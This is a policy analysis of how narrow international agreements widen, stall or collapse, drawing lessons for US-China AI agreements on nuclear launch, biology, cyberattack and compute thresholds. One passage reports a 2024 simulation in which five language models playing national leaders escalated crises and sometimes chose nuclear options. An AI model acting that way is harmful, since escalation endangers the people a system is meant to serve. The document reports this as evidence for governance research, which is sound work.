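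Functional need was present in most of these cases, but it led to expansion only when powerful governments could accept the burden. There was also a need to control nitrous oxide and a strong case for inspecting the nuclear powers' arsenals, but the regimes did not expand to cover either. The United States backed every expansion in the table, which fits Liu's finding that organisations follow their most powerful member, but it also needed a major rival's agreement for the nuclear and HFC expansions. Staff and expert groups prepared proposals and made them workable, but they don't seem to have driven any of the eight expansions by themselves.

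The regimes mostly kept regulating the same people and things as they widened. FATF relied on banks and similar businesses, the IAEA followed nuclear material, and the ozone treaty dealt with chemicals that companies made. If that pattern holds, an agreement to test frontier models for biological risks is more likely to widen than a rule for nuclear launch, which doesn't involve developers.

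## Where did narrow agreements stall, reverse or replace broader ones?

The agreements on money laundering, nuclear material and ozone are well known partly because they grew. Others stalled or collapsed, for different reasons. The 1963 ban on most nuclear tests may have reduced demand for a complete ban, an effect called crowding out. The ban on biological weapons stayed within its original limits. The United Nations shipping agency has tried to put a price on carbon, but powerful members have so far blocked it. US-Russian limits on nuclear weapons expanded for two decades and then collapsed.

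### The test ban that moved tests underground

In the 1950s nuclear tests in the atmosphere spread radioactive fallout around the world. Parents worried especially about strontium-90, which fell on pastures, got into milk and collected in children's bones. In 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom began talks on banning all tests, but they couldn't agree on inspections. Seismometers couldn't reliably distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the American government wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. By early 1963 it asked for seven visits a year, and the Soviet government offered at most three.

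In August 1963 the three governments signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect cheating from a distance. The treaty left out underground tests, which were harder to detect, so the governments could continue them as long as no radioactive debris crossed a border.

| Country | Tests up to the end of 1963 | Tests from 1964 onwards |
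|---|---|---|
| United States | about 350 | about 680 |
| Soviet Union | about 220 | about 490 |
| United Kingdom | 23 | 22 |

The later period was longer, but the average rate also rose, from about 32 tests a year to just over 40. This comparison makes the treaty look slightly worse than it should, because the earlier average includes the 1940s, when there were few tests, and a pause of almost three years from 1958. The three countries never again tested as often as in 1962, when they carried out 177 tests. American scientists had been testing underground since 1957, so the treaty completed a shift to underground testing that had already begun.

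The treaty greatly reduced fallout, although France and China refused to sign it, and France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. But it did little to slow the development of new weapons. American military leaders supported the treaty on condition that the government run an aggressive underground testing programme and keep its weapons laboratories strong. President Kennedy agreed, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. When President Carter tried to negotiate a complete test ban in the late 1970s, the laboratories were among the ban's most effective opponents.

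Public interest fell sharply. The historian Paul Boyer found that 64% of Americans named nuclear war as the country's most urgent problem in 1959, but only 16% did in 1964. In Britain, the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, which had drawn tens of thousands of people to its Easter marches, shrank quickly. The treaty contributed to this decline by removing most of the fallout, the part of the problem that had reached families directly, through contaminated milk. Relations between the superpowers had also improved after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and many activists soon turned to the Vietnam War.

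The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996, 33 years after the partial test ban, and is still not in force. It needs ratification by 44 named countries and lacks nine of those ratifications, including those of the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. In 2026 Chinese and American officials met quietly to discuss American allegations that China had resumed testing, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

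The partial ban probably helped prepare the way for the NPT of 1968, as its defenders argue, but it helped less than the decade of reactor inspections did. More than 100 countries signed the ban within months, giving up the simplest way to test a first bomb, and American and Soviet negotiators learned that they could finish a treaty together. But Ireland had already won support at the United Nations for a non-proliferation treaty in 1961, and China's first test in October 1964 gave both superpowers a new reason to want one. The talks then stalled over American plans to share control of nuclear weapons with NATO allies, until Washington dropped those plans. The partial ban also had no inspectors or staff for the NPT to take over.

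The NPT eventually helped produce the comprehensive test ban. In 1995 its members agreed to extend it indefinitely, and as part of the bargain the nuclear powers accepted a 1996 deadline for finishing a comprehensive ban. So the partial ban may have contributed to the comprehensive one, though very indirectly.

A complete nuclear test ban was probably not achievable in 1963, given the disagreement over inspections and opposition in the Senate. The partial ban more plausibly crowded out a complete one in the years that followed. As seismology improved, the technical objection to a complete ban weakened, but by then far fewer people were protesting.

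### Biological weapons first, chemical weapons later

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, and diplomats long assumed that a ban on possessing them would also cover both. In 1968 the British government proposed dealing with biological weapons separately, because an agreement on them looked easier. The Soviet Union and several non-aligned countries objected that this would reduce the pressure to ban chemical weapons, which armies had used on a large scale.

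Biological weapons were easier to ban than chemical weapons, mainly because military leaders had little interest in them. President Nixon gave up the American programme in 1969, after his advisers concluded that it added little to a country with nuclear weapons. The Soviet government dropped its objection to a separate treaty in 1971, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature the next year. To reassure governments that had wanted a single treaty covering both, Article IX committed members to keep negotiating on chemical weapons, with a view to "early agreement".

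The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993, almost 21 years after the Biological Weapons Convention. Article IX of the earlier treaty may have helped keep chemical weapons on the agenda, but it doesn't explain the timing. Iraq's use of chemical weapons against Iran and its own Kurdish population in the 1980s made the problem urgent. In 1987 the Soviet government accepted inspections at short notice, which it had resisted for decades, and the end of the Cold War made the remaining negotiations much easier. This is weak evidence for spillover. It also doesn't prove that those who objected to separate treaties in 1968 were right, because a joint treaty might have left both kinds of weapon unregulated until the 1990s.

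The later chemical weapons treaty was much stronger. As Wasil and colleagues describe, its organisation carries out routine inspections, can send inspectors to any member at another member's request, and oversees the destruction of stockpiles. The biological convention has no inspectors. Its members are supposed to consult each other about suspected violations and can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

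The Soviet government began a huge secret weapons programme soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only from defectors, starting in 1989.

This was a very clear case of functional need, because members couldn't achieve the convention's original goal without a way to detect cheating. From 1995 they negotiated a protocol that would have required countries to declare relevant laboratories and accept visits. The American government rejected the draft in July 2001 because it worried about exposing companies' commercial secrets and argued that visits wouldn't catch a country determined to cheat. The second objection had some force, since a useful chemical arsenal takes tonnes of material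 and large plants, whereas a government can grow a dangerous microbe in the same equipment it uses for vaccines.

That autumn, someone posted anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists, and five people died. In December, the American delegation nonetheless proposed ending the negotiations on the protocol, and they never resumed. The Financial Action Task Force, by contrast, had taken seven weeks that autumn to extend its rules to terrorist financing. Both cases involved a shock and an existing agreement, but the American government wanted to expand the financial rules and opposed the protocol.

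Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have discussed verification again and set up a small support office, but the convention still works much as it did when it took effect in 1975. Schmitter called this kind of outcome "encapsulation" and thought it the most likely one.

The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours limited government, draws a different lesson from the Soviet programme. Its *AI Dialogue with China* argues that the United States should talk to China about AI but sign nothing, because an honest party would restrain itself while a dishonest one cheated in secret. This is a good argument against unverified limits on valuable technology, but it's less persuasive against treaties in general, since governments built a working inspection system for chemical weapons. That system has sometimes failed, notably when Syria used chemical weapons after joining.

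### A carbon price for ships

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) began work in 1959, mainly to make shipping safer, and its remit then widened repeatedly. In March 1967 the tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall and spilled about 120,000 tonnes of crude oil. The accident led to a broad convention on pollution from ships in 1973. Governments added rules on air pollution in 1997 and on the energy efficiency of new ships in 2011. By 2023 they had agreed to aim for net-zero greenhouse gas emissions by about 2050.

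The next step was to charge shipowners for their emissions. No other industry has a worldwide carbon price. In April 2025 delegates approved the Net-Zero Framework, which would set two limits, one stricter than the other, on a ship's emissions per unit of energy used, and tighten both every year. Owners would pay $100 per tonne for emissions between the two limits and $380 per tonne for emissions above the looser one. The money would go into a fund, partly to help developing countries.

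After approval, the charge still needed a vote on adoption that October. By then the American government had threatened sanctions and visa restrictions against countries that supported the charge. Delegates voted 57 to 49 for a Saudi proposal to postpone the decision for a year.

The framework seemed to be recovering in early September 2026, when it came through talks largely intact (Schuler 2026, *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks*). But on 4 December governments postponed the decision again. World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) says that most countries supported the core design, including the two limits and the fund, and that a handful delayed the decision.

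The delegates also agreed to circulate a weaker outline from the chair of the climate talks, which Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) describes. It would start with a single limit that splits into two at an unspecified date, and it doesn't say what the new targets would be. Shipowners who missed their target could invest in clean shipping projects, and possibly earn a return, instead of paying into the fund. Governments will meet again in April 2027, but they may not accept even this version. The American government wants no mandatory charge and has proposed a voluntary reward scheme that would count liquefied natural gas as an eligible fuel, according to MarineLink's *IMO Talks End Without Decision on Shipping Carbon Price* (2026). Any carbon price would now begin in 2029 at the earliest, and ships would first have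 to comply in 2030.

The charge would have covered the same ships and owners that the IMO already regulates, and officials could have checked it using fuel records that ships already keep. The regimes that widened mostly did so by relying on familiar targets and tools like these, but those are not enough to make a regime widen. The difference here was the cost. A rule on hull design makes a ship somewhat more expensive, while a carbon price threatens oil producers' sales and moves money between countries.

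The IMO's procedures should have made expansion easier than in most organisations. Two-thirds of the parties to the pollution convention can adopt a change, which then takes effect unless objections come from a third of the parties or from parties with half the world's shipping tonnage. The United States had no formal veto under those procedures, so it went outside them and got its way by threatening other countries. Majority voting in an AI agreement might give similarly little protection against a government that can restrict visas, trade or access to chips.

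The framework is still under negotiation. ABC News' *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* (2026) quotes the IMO's secretary-general as seeing "tangible progress", though a campaigner compared the talks to Groundhog Day. For now, the IMO can discuss climate and set efficiency standards, but it can't charge for emissions.

### How US-Russian limits grew and unwound

American and Soviet leaders signed their first limits on long-range nuclear weapons in 1972. Later agreements covered more kinds of weapon and had much better verification. The table lists the main ones.

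| Agreement | What it did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Limited defences against missiles | United States withdrew, 2002 |
| SALT I interim agreement, 1972 | Froze the number of missile launchers | Expired, 1977 |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | United States withdrew, 2019 |
| START I, 1991 | Cut long-range arsenals to 6,000 warheads each | Expired, 2009 |
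| New START, 2010 | Cut deployed long-range warheads to 1,550 each | Expired, 2026 |

For about 20 years this was a fairly good example of build-up, with some spillover. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union could check each other only with satellites and similar equipment. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors visited the other side's bases and watched missiles being destroyed. The United States created an On-Site Inspection Agency for this work in 1988. The same agency later took on the inspections under START I, as Wasil and colleagues report, and this is good evidence of spillover. Under START I, inspectors were also stationed permanently outside certain missile factories, where they could check any vehicle large enough to hold a missile.

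The retreat was uneven. START II, signed in 1993, never took effect. A short treaty in 2002 set lower limits on warheads but had no inspections of its own. In 2010 New START lowered the limits and kept regular inspections, but dropped permanent monitoring at factories. The limits on missile defence had ended by then, and those on medium-range missiles ended in 2019.

The war in Ukraine caused most of the remaining damage to US-Russian arms control. Inspections under the New START treaty had stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic, and in August 2022 Russia refused to restart them. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, citing Western support for Ukraine. Russia and the United States both said they would stay within the treaty's numerical limits, but they could no longer properly check each other's compliance.

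New START expired on 5 February 2026. It allowed only one extension, which the two governments had used in 2021. Putin had offered to keep to the central limits while they negotiated a new agreement, but Donald Trump refused (Arms Control Association, *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?*, 2026). There were reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, but Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, saw little agreement on what a future treaty might contain.

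The US government's stated reason was that it wanted a new era of arms control that included China. A demand for a broader agreement helped to end a narrow one, and so far nothing has replaced it. The Chinese government has traditionally said it will not negotiate until the United States and Russia make deep cuts, because its own arsenal is much smaller.

On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no timetable. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that Putin said the statement wouldn't force countries to comply with anything. The next day the Russian deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, saw no grounds to expect formal talks with the United States, with or without China, according to *Рябков* (2026) in the Moscow newspaper Kommersant. The five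 main nuclear powers have held a regular dialogue since 2010 without tangible results on disarmament.

Scope and authority have both shrunk, so this is spill-back in Schmitter's original sense. But some gains have lasted. The two countries destroyed thousands of missiles and have far fewer warheads than in the 1980s, and rebuilding those arsenals would take many years.

The nuclear treaties were unusually easy to undo. Each had an expiry date or an exit clause. Disputes went to joint commissions of officials from the two governments, which could decide only by consensus. When relations broke down, there were no independent staff or other members to keep the agreement going. The Financial Action Task Force, by contrast, suspended Russia and kept operating. An AI agreement between only the United States and China would have the same weakness as the nuclear treaties. China already ended one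 set of nuclear talks after a single meeting in November 2023, because of American arms transfers to Taiwan.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships and aircraft carriers, and in 1930 the United States, Britain and Japan extended the limits to cruisers, destroyers and submarines. In 1934 Japan announced that it would leave. R Street argues that the treaty had reorganised the other navies around limits that Japan no longer recognised. That is a disadvantage of relying on an agreement, but leaving also hurt Japan, because the United States could then build many more ships.

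### Does a small measure reduce support for a big one?

The test ban is a single case, and nobody can observe what the protesters would have done without it. Experiments can isolate crowding out better, but they have to study ordinary people instead of governments.

In 2019 researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Fordham universities published six experiments on energy policy. Participants imagined they were policymakers and decided whether to introduce a carbon tax of $40 a tonne. Some were also offered a "nudge", which would enrol households in a renewable energy plan unless they opted out. The nudge would reduce emissions much less than the tax, but it seemed almost free. These participants could choose both policies.

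| Participants | Support for the tax alone, or when asked about it first | Support when the nudge was also available, or came first |
|---|---|---|
| 201 people online | 70% | 55% |
| 401 people online | 72% | 63% (not significant) |
| 399 people online, told more about the tax's costs | 46% | 38% (not significant) |
| 402 people online, told more about the tax's costs | 45% | 26% |
| 409 people online | 61% | 43% |
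| 321 graduates of a public policy school | 76% | 59% |
| 379 people online | 70% | 60% (not significant) |

Support fell in all seven comparisons, by between 8 and 19 percentage points. Three of the drops were not statistically significant at the 5% level, but the combined effect across the studies was clear. The policy graduates are the most relevant group here, and their training did not prevent the drop in support. More than half of all the graduates surveyed had held jobs in which they influenced public policy.

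Support for the carbon tax stayed at 44% when the alternative was a nudge to save for retirement, which suggests that people were not simply averse to adopting two policies at once. The nudge reduced support for the tax only when it addressed the same problem. Considering the tax first did not reduce support for the nudge. The effect also appeared in retirement policy, where a savings nudge reduced support for expanding social security from 59% to 41% among online participants.

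In the last experiment, the researchers removed the effect in two ways. When they told participants that the nudge would make only a small difference to emissions, 72% supported the tax, compared with 60% of those who saw the nudge without this information. When they explained that the government could use the tax revenue to cut other taxes, 73% supported it. About 80% of participants still supported the nudge in either case. So being honest about a small measure's limits seems to preserve support for the larger one, with very little loss of support for the small one.

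These results suggest that governments should say what a narrow AI agreement leaves out. A leader who presents a rule about nuclear launch as proof that AI is under control may make stricter rules harder to pass. The leader could probably avoid this by saying that the rule doesn't regulate the models themselves.

The results are less certain to apply to treaties. The choices were hypothetical, and participants made them within minutes. Diplomats have more information and stronger interests, and a government that opposes inspections will do so even if nobody offers it a smaller measure. The experiments are more relevant to voters and campaigners, whose pressure did matter in 1963. They also measure only the immediate effect of a small policy, so they miss effects that take years, such as new solar companies growing and starting to lobby.

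### When early steps build supporters

Research on those slower effects in climate policy is more encouraging. Economists have long recommended a carbon price as the cheapest way to cut emissions, but most governments began with subsidies and technology standards. *Policy sequencing toward decarbonization* (Meckling, Sterner and Wagner, 2017) argues that this order helped in California and the European Union, because early policies made clean technology cheaper and created industries with an interest in further action.

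*What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way* (Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes "ratcheting up", where a policy becomes stricter, from "ratcheting out", where it covers more sectors, issues or places. In either case, the early policy has to weaken whatever was blocking the later one. The paper lists four kinds of barrier: high costs, opposition from groups that would lose, weak institutions, and the fear that other countries will do nothing.

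Germany is their clearest example. In 2000 the government guaranteed producers of renewable power a fixed price for many years. Solar power was then so expensive that it needed support of around €500 per megawatt-hour. The guarantee attracted manufacturers and investors from outside the established utilities, which had been reluctant to change. Costs fell steeply, partly because of growth in other countries, and the new companies and investors became a strong lobby for continuing the policy. The government had aimed to get 20% of electricity from renewables by 2020. It later raised that target to 30%, then set a target of at least 80% for 2050.

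In California, clean energy companies helped defeat a 2010 ballot proposal that would have suspended the state's main climate law. The political scientist Nina Kelsey calls this feedback a "green spiral", in which a growing industry supports stricter policy, which makes the industry grow further. *Step-by-Step*, an article on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, adds that subsidies get more expensive as the industry grows, so governments can't rely on them indefinitely.

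The wider evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff's *Policy sequencing towards carbon pricing among the world's largest emitters* (2022) studied the G20 economies and 18 other large emitters and found a consistent pattern of policy sequences leading to carbon pricing. But their working paper, *Policy Sequencing Towards Carbon Pricing* (2022), describes the sample as countries that eventually adopted a national carbon price. Such a sample can show that these countries adopted a price late, but not how many others took the same early steps and stopped there, or whether the early steps caused the later ones. Pahle and colleagues, who developed the same framework further in *Sequencing to Ratchet Up Climate Policy Stringency* (2018), accept that cause is very hard to establish and warn that early policies can also divert governments from carbon pricing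 or lock in a poor approach.

A small measure may immediately reduce public demand for a larger one (crowding out) while slowly creating businesses that want the larger one (sequencing). Which effect is stronger probably depends on who gains from the first step. Germany's guarantee paid companies that would profit from going further. The partial test ban did roughly the opposite, because getting it required concessions that included a well-funded underground testing programme and strong laboratories, and those laboratories had good reason to resist a full ban. The biological convention created few organised groups that wanted inspections, and the companies that would have been inspected mostly opposed them.

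Most of this climate research concerns policies within one country or bloc, where a new industry can lobby its own government. Downs uses game theory to explain a further difficulty with treaties. Some agreements only require coordination, such as rules for handling emergencies at sea or reporting nuclear accidents, and nobody gains by breaking them once they exist. Others need some threat of punishment because they resemble a prisoner's dilemma, in which every country is better off if all comply, but each would do even better by cheating while the rest comply. New organisations tend to start with coordination or statements of principle because that is when mistrust is highest.

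Downs found a correlation of 0.74 between how demanding an agreement was and how strong its enforcement was, across a set of environmental agreements. A channel for reporting AI incidents is close to pure coordination, since both governments want to avoid a dangerous misunderstanding. A limit on training frontier models is much closer to a prisoner's dilemma. Years of successful incident reporting would give officials experience of working together, but wouldn't give either government a way to catch or punish the other for secretly training a more powerful model.

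## Which AI domains cannot be governed without governing frontier models?

The global regimes that widened mostly followed the same banks, materials or companies into a neighbouring problem. A narrow AI agreement could widen in this way only if its subject has a technical link to frontier models. Three questions help to judge how strong the link is:

1. Can governments keep the rule by controlling the end use alone? If so, they never need to examine a model.
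2. Does the danger come from a model's general capability? If it comes from small specialised software, rules for frontier models would miss it.
3. Could the same inspection tools serve general oversight? If so, governments could widen the agreement without building a new inspectorate.

Functional pressure should be strongest where the answers are no, yes and yes.

| Domain | Is end-use control enough? | Does general capability matter? | Are the tools reusable? | Link |
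|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear launch | Yes | No | No | Very weak |
| Autonomous weapons | In principle, but hard to verify | Mostly no | Hardly | Weak |
| Biological misuse | Partly | Increasingly | Model tests yes, DNA screening no | Strong only if governments test models |
| Cyberattack | No | Yes | Yes | Strong |
| Advanced chips | Only for rules on where chips go | Yes, with computing power as a rough proxy | Yes | Strongest |

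### Nuclear launch and autonomous weapons

A government can keep people in charge of nuclear launch through its own orders, training and equipment, whatever models its companies build. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers Briefing Book* (2026) argues that analysts should often examine the whole system of people and machines. Nuclear launch is a good example, because a rule requiring human control would prohibit even a crude automatic trigger but allow the same command to draft press releases with a frontier model.

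The boundary is less clear when AI advises the person who decides. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that the American plan for AI-supported military command includes connecting that system to nuclear command. They also describe a 2024 experiment in which five language models played national leaders in simulated crises. All five escalated, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear options. Governments might therefore want to restrict AI in early warning as well as in launch. But they could do this by keeping such models out of warning systems, and inspectors checking those systems would learn nothing about how companies train models.

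A rule that a person must approve each target also regulates end use. A drone can recognise a vehicle with a small specialised model on its own chip, so licensing frontier models wouldn't prevent this. The link between weapons and frontier models may grow, since defence contractors have formed partnerships with frontier AI companies and already sell command software that assigns tasks to drones.

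Even so, verification would be difficult. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) rates rules on AI-enabled weapons as verifiable to a "very limited" degree today, and to a "limited" degree after five years of serious effort. Weapons move, armies keep them secret, and a software update could remove the approval step. Fujimoto and Benz contrast this with the INF Treaty, under which inspectors measured neutrons to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical. Nobody has an equivalent instrument for software. An autonomous weapons treaty would therefore give officials few tools they could reuse in a data centre.

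### Biology: screening DNA orders or testing models

Someone who wants to build a virus from its published genetic sequence usually has to order pieces of DNA from a company. Many of these companies compare each order with a database of sequences from dangerous organisms. If they find a match, staff check who the customer is and why they want the DNA, and may refuse the order. This end-use control works the same way whether the customer got the idea from a chatbot or a textbook, and inspecting the DNA company would reveal nothing about AI.

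Customers can evade screening by finding a company that doesn't screen, splitting an order between several companies, or buying a machine that makes DNA in the laboratory. Screening also doesn't cover pathogens collected from nature. In 2025 researchers at Microsoft reported in *Science* that AI protein-design software could rewrite the sequences of toxins so that screening programs missed many of them. The researchers and screening companies then updated the programs, which caught about 97% of the sequences most likely to work. So this end-use control was improved, at least that time, without regulating the design software.

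Testing a model before release addresses a different part of the problem, the practical knowledge of how to grow, handle and spread a pathogen. Evaluators ask the model for help, try to get around its safeguards, and measure whether beginners do better with it than with an internet search. According to the ICT4Peace Foundation, non-experts who use advanced models can now write laboratory protocols of nearly expert quality. A good protocol doesn't give a beginner the skill to carry it out, but in 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI added biological safeguards to general-purpose models because they could not rule out that the models would help a beginner make a weapon.

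Specialised models remain relevant alongside general ones. Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump later revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its threshold for other models. A regime that tested only the largest general models would miss dangerous biological design tools.

A biological agreement could therefore require governments to screen DNA orders, test AI models, or both. A screening treaty would be useful but very unlikely to spread to frontier AI. If governments agreed to test models, widening the agreement would be a much smaller step. Doing both would be sensible, but a government that wanted to avoid oversight of its AI companies could offer screening as a substitute for testing.

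### Cyberattack

A cyberattack has no equivalent of the DNA company. Police can prosecute hackers and companies can repair their software, but an attacker may be anonymous and in another country. It is also hard to forbid the harmful use while allowing the helpful one, because finding a flaw to fix takes the same skill as finding one to exploit.

Hackers used to depend on specialised tools written by experts. But Claude Mythos, which found the previously unknown vulnerabilities that Anthropic announced in April 2026, is a general-purpose model. MacCarthy and Schonander describe Claude Fable 5 as a version of Mythos with safeguards that block sensitive questions about both cybersecurity and biology. One developer therefore has to manage both risks in the same model. In *Converging Risks*, the Federation of American Scientists similarly treats AI as a general-purpose capability that has entered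 biology, cyber operations and nuclear stability.

The American government responded by controlling the models. It has since lifted its export restrictions on Fable 5 but still limits Mythos 5 to approved American users. A separate executive order in June 2026 told agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers would give the government up to 30 days' access to certain frontier models before release. According to the GCSP article, the order focuses on cybersecurity and rejects mandatory licensing. Concern about one danger thus led officials to govern general-purpose models directly, though only in one country and partly through voluntary measures.

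The same early access would also help evaluators test for biological risks, but the tests are still weak. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, judges in its *Summary* (2026) that AI capabilities are outpacing evaluators' ability to test them. Evaluators also need a way to detect when a developer submits a weaker model than the one it plans to use.

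### Why counting computing power reaches every large training run

A model's training can be measured in arithmetic operations. For a typical language model,

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model and tokens are the words, or pieces of words, in its training text. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives the example of INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of text, which took about 6 × 10^22 operations.

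Many proposals put the threshold for frontier models near 10^26 training operations. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and perhaps 40% of that in real training. At that rate, a developer would need about 29,000 H100s for 100 days to reach the threshold. The world's largest known data centre has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. It could do the same work in about two days.

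The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) explains that computing power is easier to govern than data or algorithms because large clusters of chips are hard to hide, governments can withhold chips, and inspectors can measure how much computing a cluster can do. The chip supply chain is also unusually narrow. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, finds that only one to three companies can carry out many of its steps, whereas each of the nuclear-related goods under export control has between six and 59 manufacturers.

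An inspector cannot determine a model's purpose by counting operations. The same 29,000 chips could train a model for translation, chemistry or both, and the threshold would apply either way. A binding limit on training would therefore meet the first condition of the three-part test by covering general-purpose models from the start. Belfield says governments use computing power as a proxy because they often learn what a model can do only after the developer has trained it.

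IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* distinguishes checks on where chips are, who has them and what they do. A government can enforce rules about where chips are without knowing anything about training. But anyone who wanted to monitor training would first need to know where the chips were, much as nuclear inspectors first needed accounts of nuclear material.

Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that governments would need largely the same infrastructure to steer or slow AI development as to halt it. That infrastructure could be extensive. A draft treaty that Barnett co-wrote, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22. It would also bar anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent,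 outside a monitored site.

### How the count loses its grip

Developers need fewer operations each year to reach the same capability, thanks to better algorithms and data. If the requirement falls by a factor of *g* each year, then after *t* years

operations needed = operations needed today ÷ *g*^*t*.

The table applies this to a model that takes 10^26 operations today.

| Yearly improvement | Operations needed after three years | H100s needed for 100 days |
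|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.3 × 10^25 | about 3,600 |
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10^24 | about 1,100 |
| 10 times | 10^23 | about 29 |
| 50 times | 8 × 10^20 | fewer than one |

As algorithms improve, training a model to a given level of capability takes less compute each year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that the compute needed falls by a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% chance that the true factor lies between 2 and 50. Scher and colleagues use a factor of 3. At the higher rates, a compute threshold that only large companies can reach today would miss equally capable models from a small office within a few years.

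The bottom rows probably overstate what a secret project could do. Epoch AI thinks much of the improvement comes from better data, including data that stronger models generate, and from methods that work mainly at large scale. A small secret project might not get all of these gains.

Advocates of thresholds disagree about which way the thresholds should move. Belfield expects them to rise, so that they continue to cover only a few leading systems as the computing power behind those systems grows (currently about fivefold a year). Barnett, whose approach is meant to keep everyone below a fixed level of danger, expects them to fall because a model at any given level gets cheaper to train. Inspectors would then have to watch ever smaller clusters, and governments would eventually have to restrict research on better algorithms too. This would be functional spillover in Haas's sense, since the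 original limit would fail without the new ones.

Distributed training is a second problem. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies that spread one training run across several data centres from communities that pool computers over the internet. The companies' sites would still be large enough to find. The online communities could be much harder to monitor, but in December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that their biggest runs used about a thousandth of the computing power of leading models. Their runs had been growing about 20-fold a year. At that rate they would catch up with leading models in about five and a half years, though Epoch AI doubts that they could gather enough chips this decade. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) acknowledges that highly effective training across thousands of consumer devices would undermine checks that focus on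 AI chips.

Developers can also improve a model after the count has ended. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists several ways, such as letting the model reason for longer or fine-tuning it (training it further on a narrower task). Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original computing power. A frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but Barnett says a few are enough to run it. Counting therefore works much better before a dangerous model exists than afterwards.

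### What inspectors could verify today

Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude that governments can't yet verify each other's compliance with rules on data-centre computing, but could after about five years of serious effort. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) likewise finds that the vast majority of verification methods need years of research before they can be used.

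Recent work is at an early stage. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements from an Nvidia H200 to study whether a chip's electricity use can confirm that the chip is doing the work its owner declared. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) offers a schematic design for a device that would record all data entering and leaving a cluster. The design does not specify which kinds of work governments should forbid, so the same records could support many different rules.

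Some tools already work between parties that trust each other a little. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration in which Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the nonprofit OpenMined inspected a program together, then ran it on private data from more than one organisation without revealing the data. Harack thinks regulators could use this approach at scale now for commercial models, but wouldn't rely on the underlying hardware if the United States or China tried hard to break it.

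Even simple checks need money and staff. IAPS reports that in July 2026 the US export-control agency was struggling to apply its existing enforcement methods, largely because of a small budget and outdated technology.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes chips that could prove how their owners had used them, and suggests that voluntary checks between governments could develop into a formal agreement. The same chips could verify a limit on model size or a minimum score on a safety test. This is a plausible route to spillover, but rival governments have not yet tried it.

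### Would governments refuse the first step?

Governments can also see a strong technical link, and may refuse a narrow deal because it could lead to broader control. Several did so in the 1990s over European powers on trade in services. MacCarthy and Schonander expect China to regard any pressure on its open-source models as a "backdoor" attempt to hold back its AI industry, so they would leave open-source policy and chip export controls out of the US-China talks. That might make the talks easier to hold, but it would remove the subject with the strongest link to general oversight.

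The record so far fits this objection. The only specific limit on AI that the American and Chinese leaders have both affirmed concerns nuclear launch, where the link to frontier models is weakest. But that limit required them to give up very little, so fear that it would lead to broader controls may have played no part in their choice. MacCarthy and Schonander are American commentators predicting a Chinese reaction, and their prediction is weaker evidence than a refusal by the Chinese government.

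If governments expect controls to expand, later control could also become harder. Barnett warns that governments that foresee a ban might stockpile chips before it starts and might refuse to let anyone count the chips in their military data centres.

Belfield openly predicts that early AI institutions will create pressure to close loopholes, and offers governments a reason to join anyway. Under the proposal, only countries with certified regulation could import the most advanced chips. This might persuade countries that depend on imports, but it would do less to persuade the United States, which has great influence over the chip supply, or China, if it learned to make enough good chips of its own.

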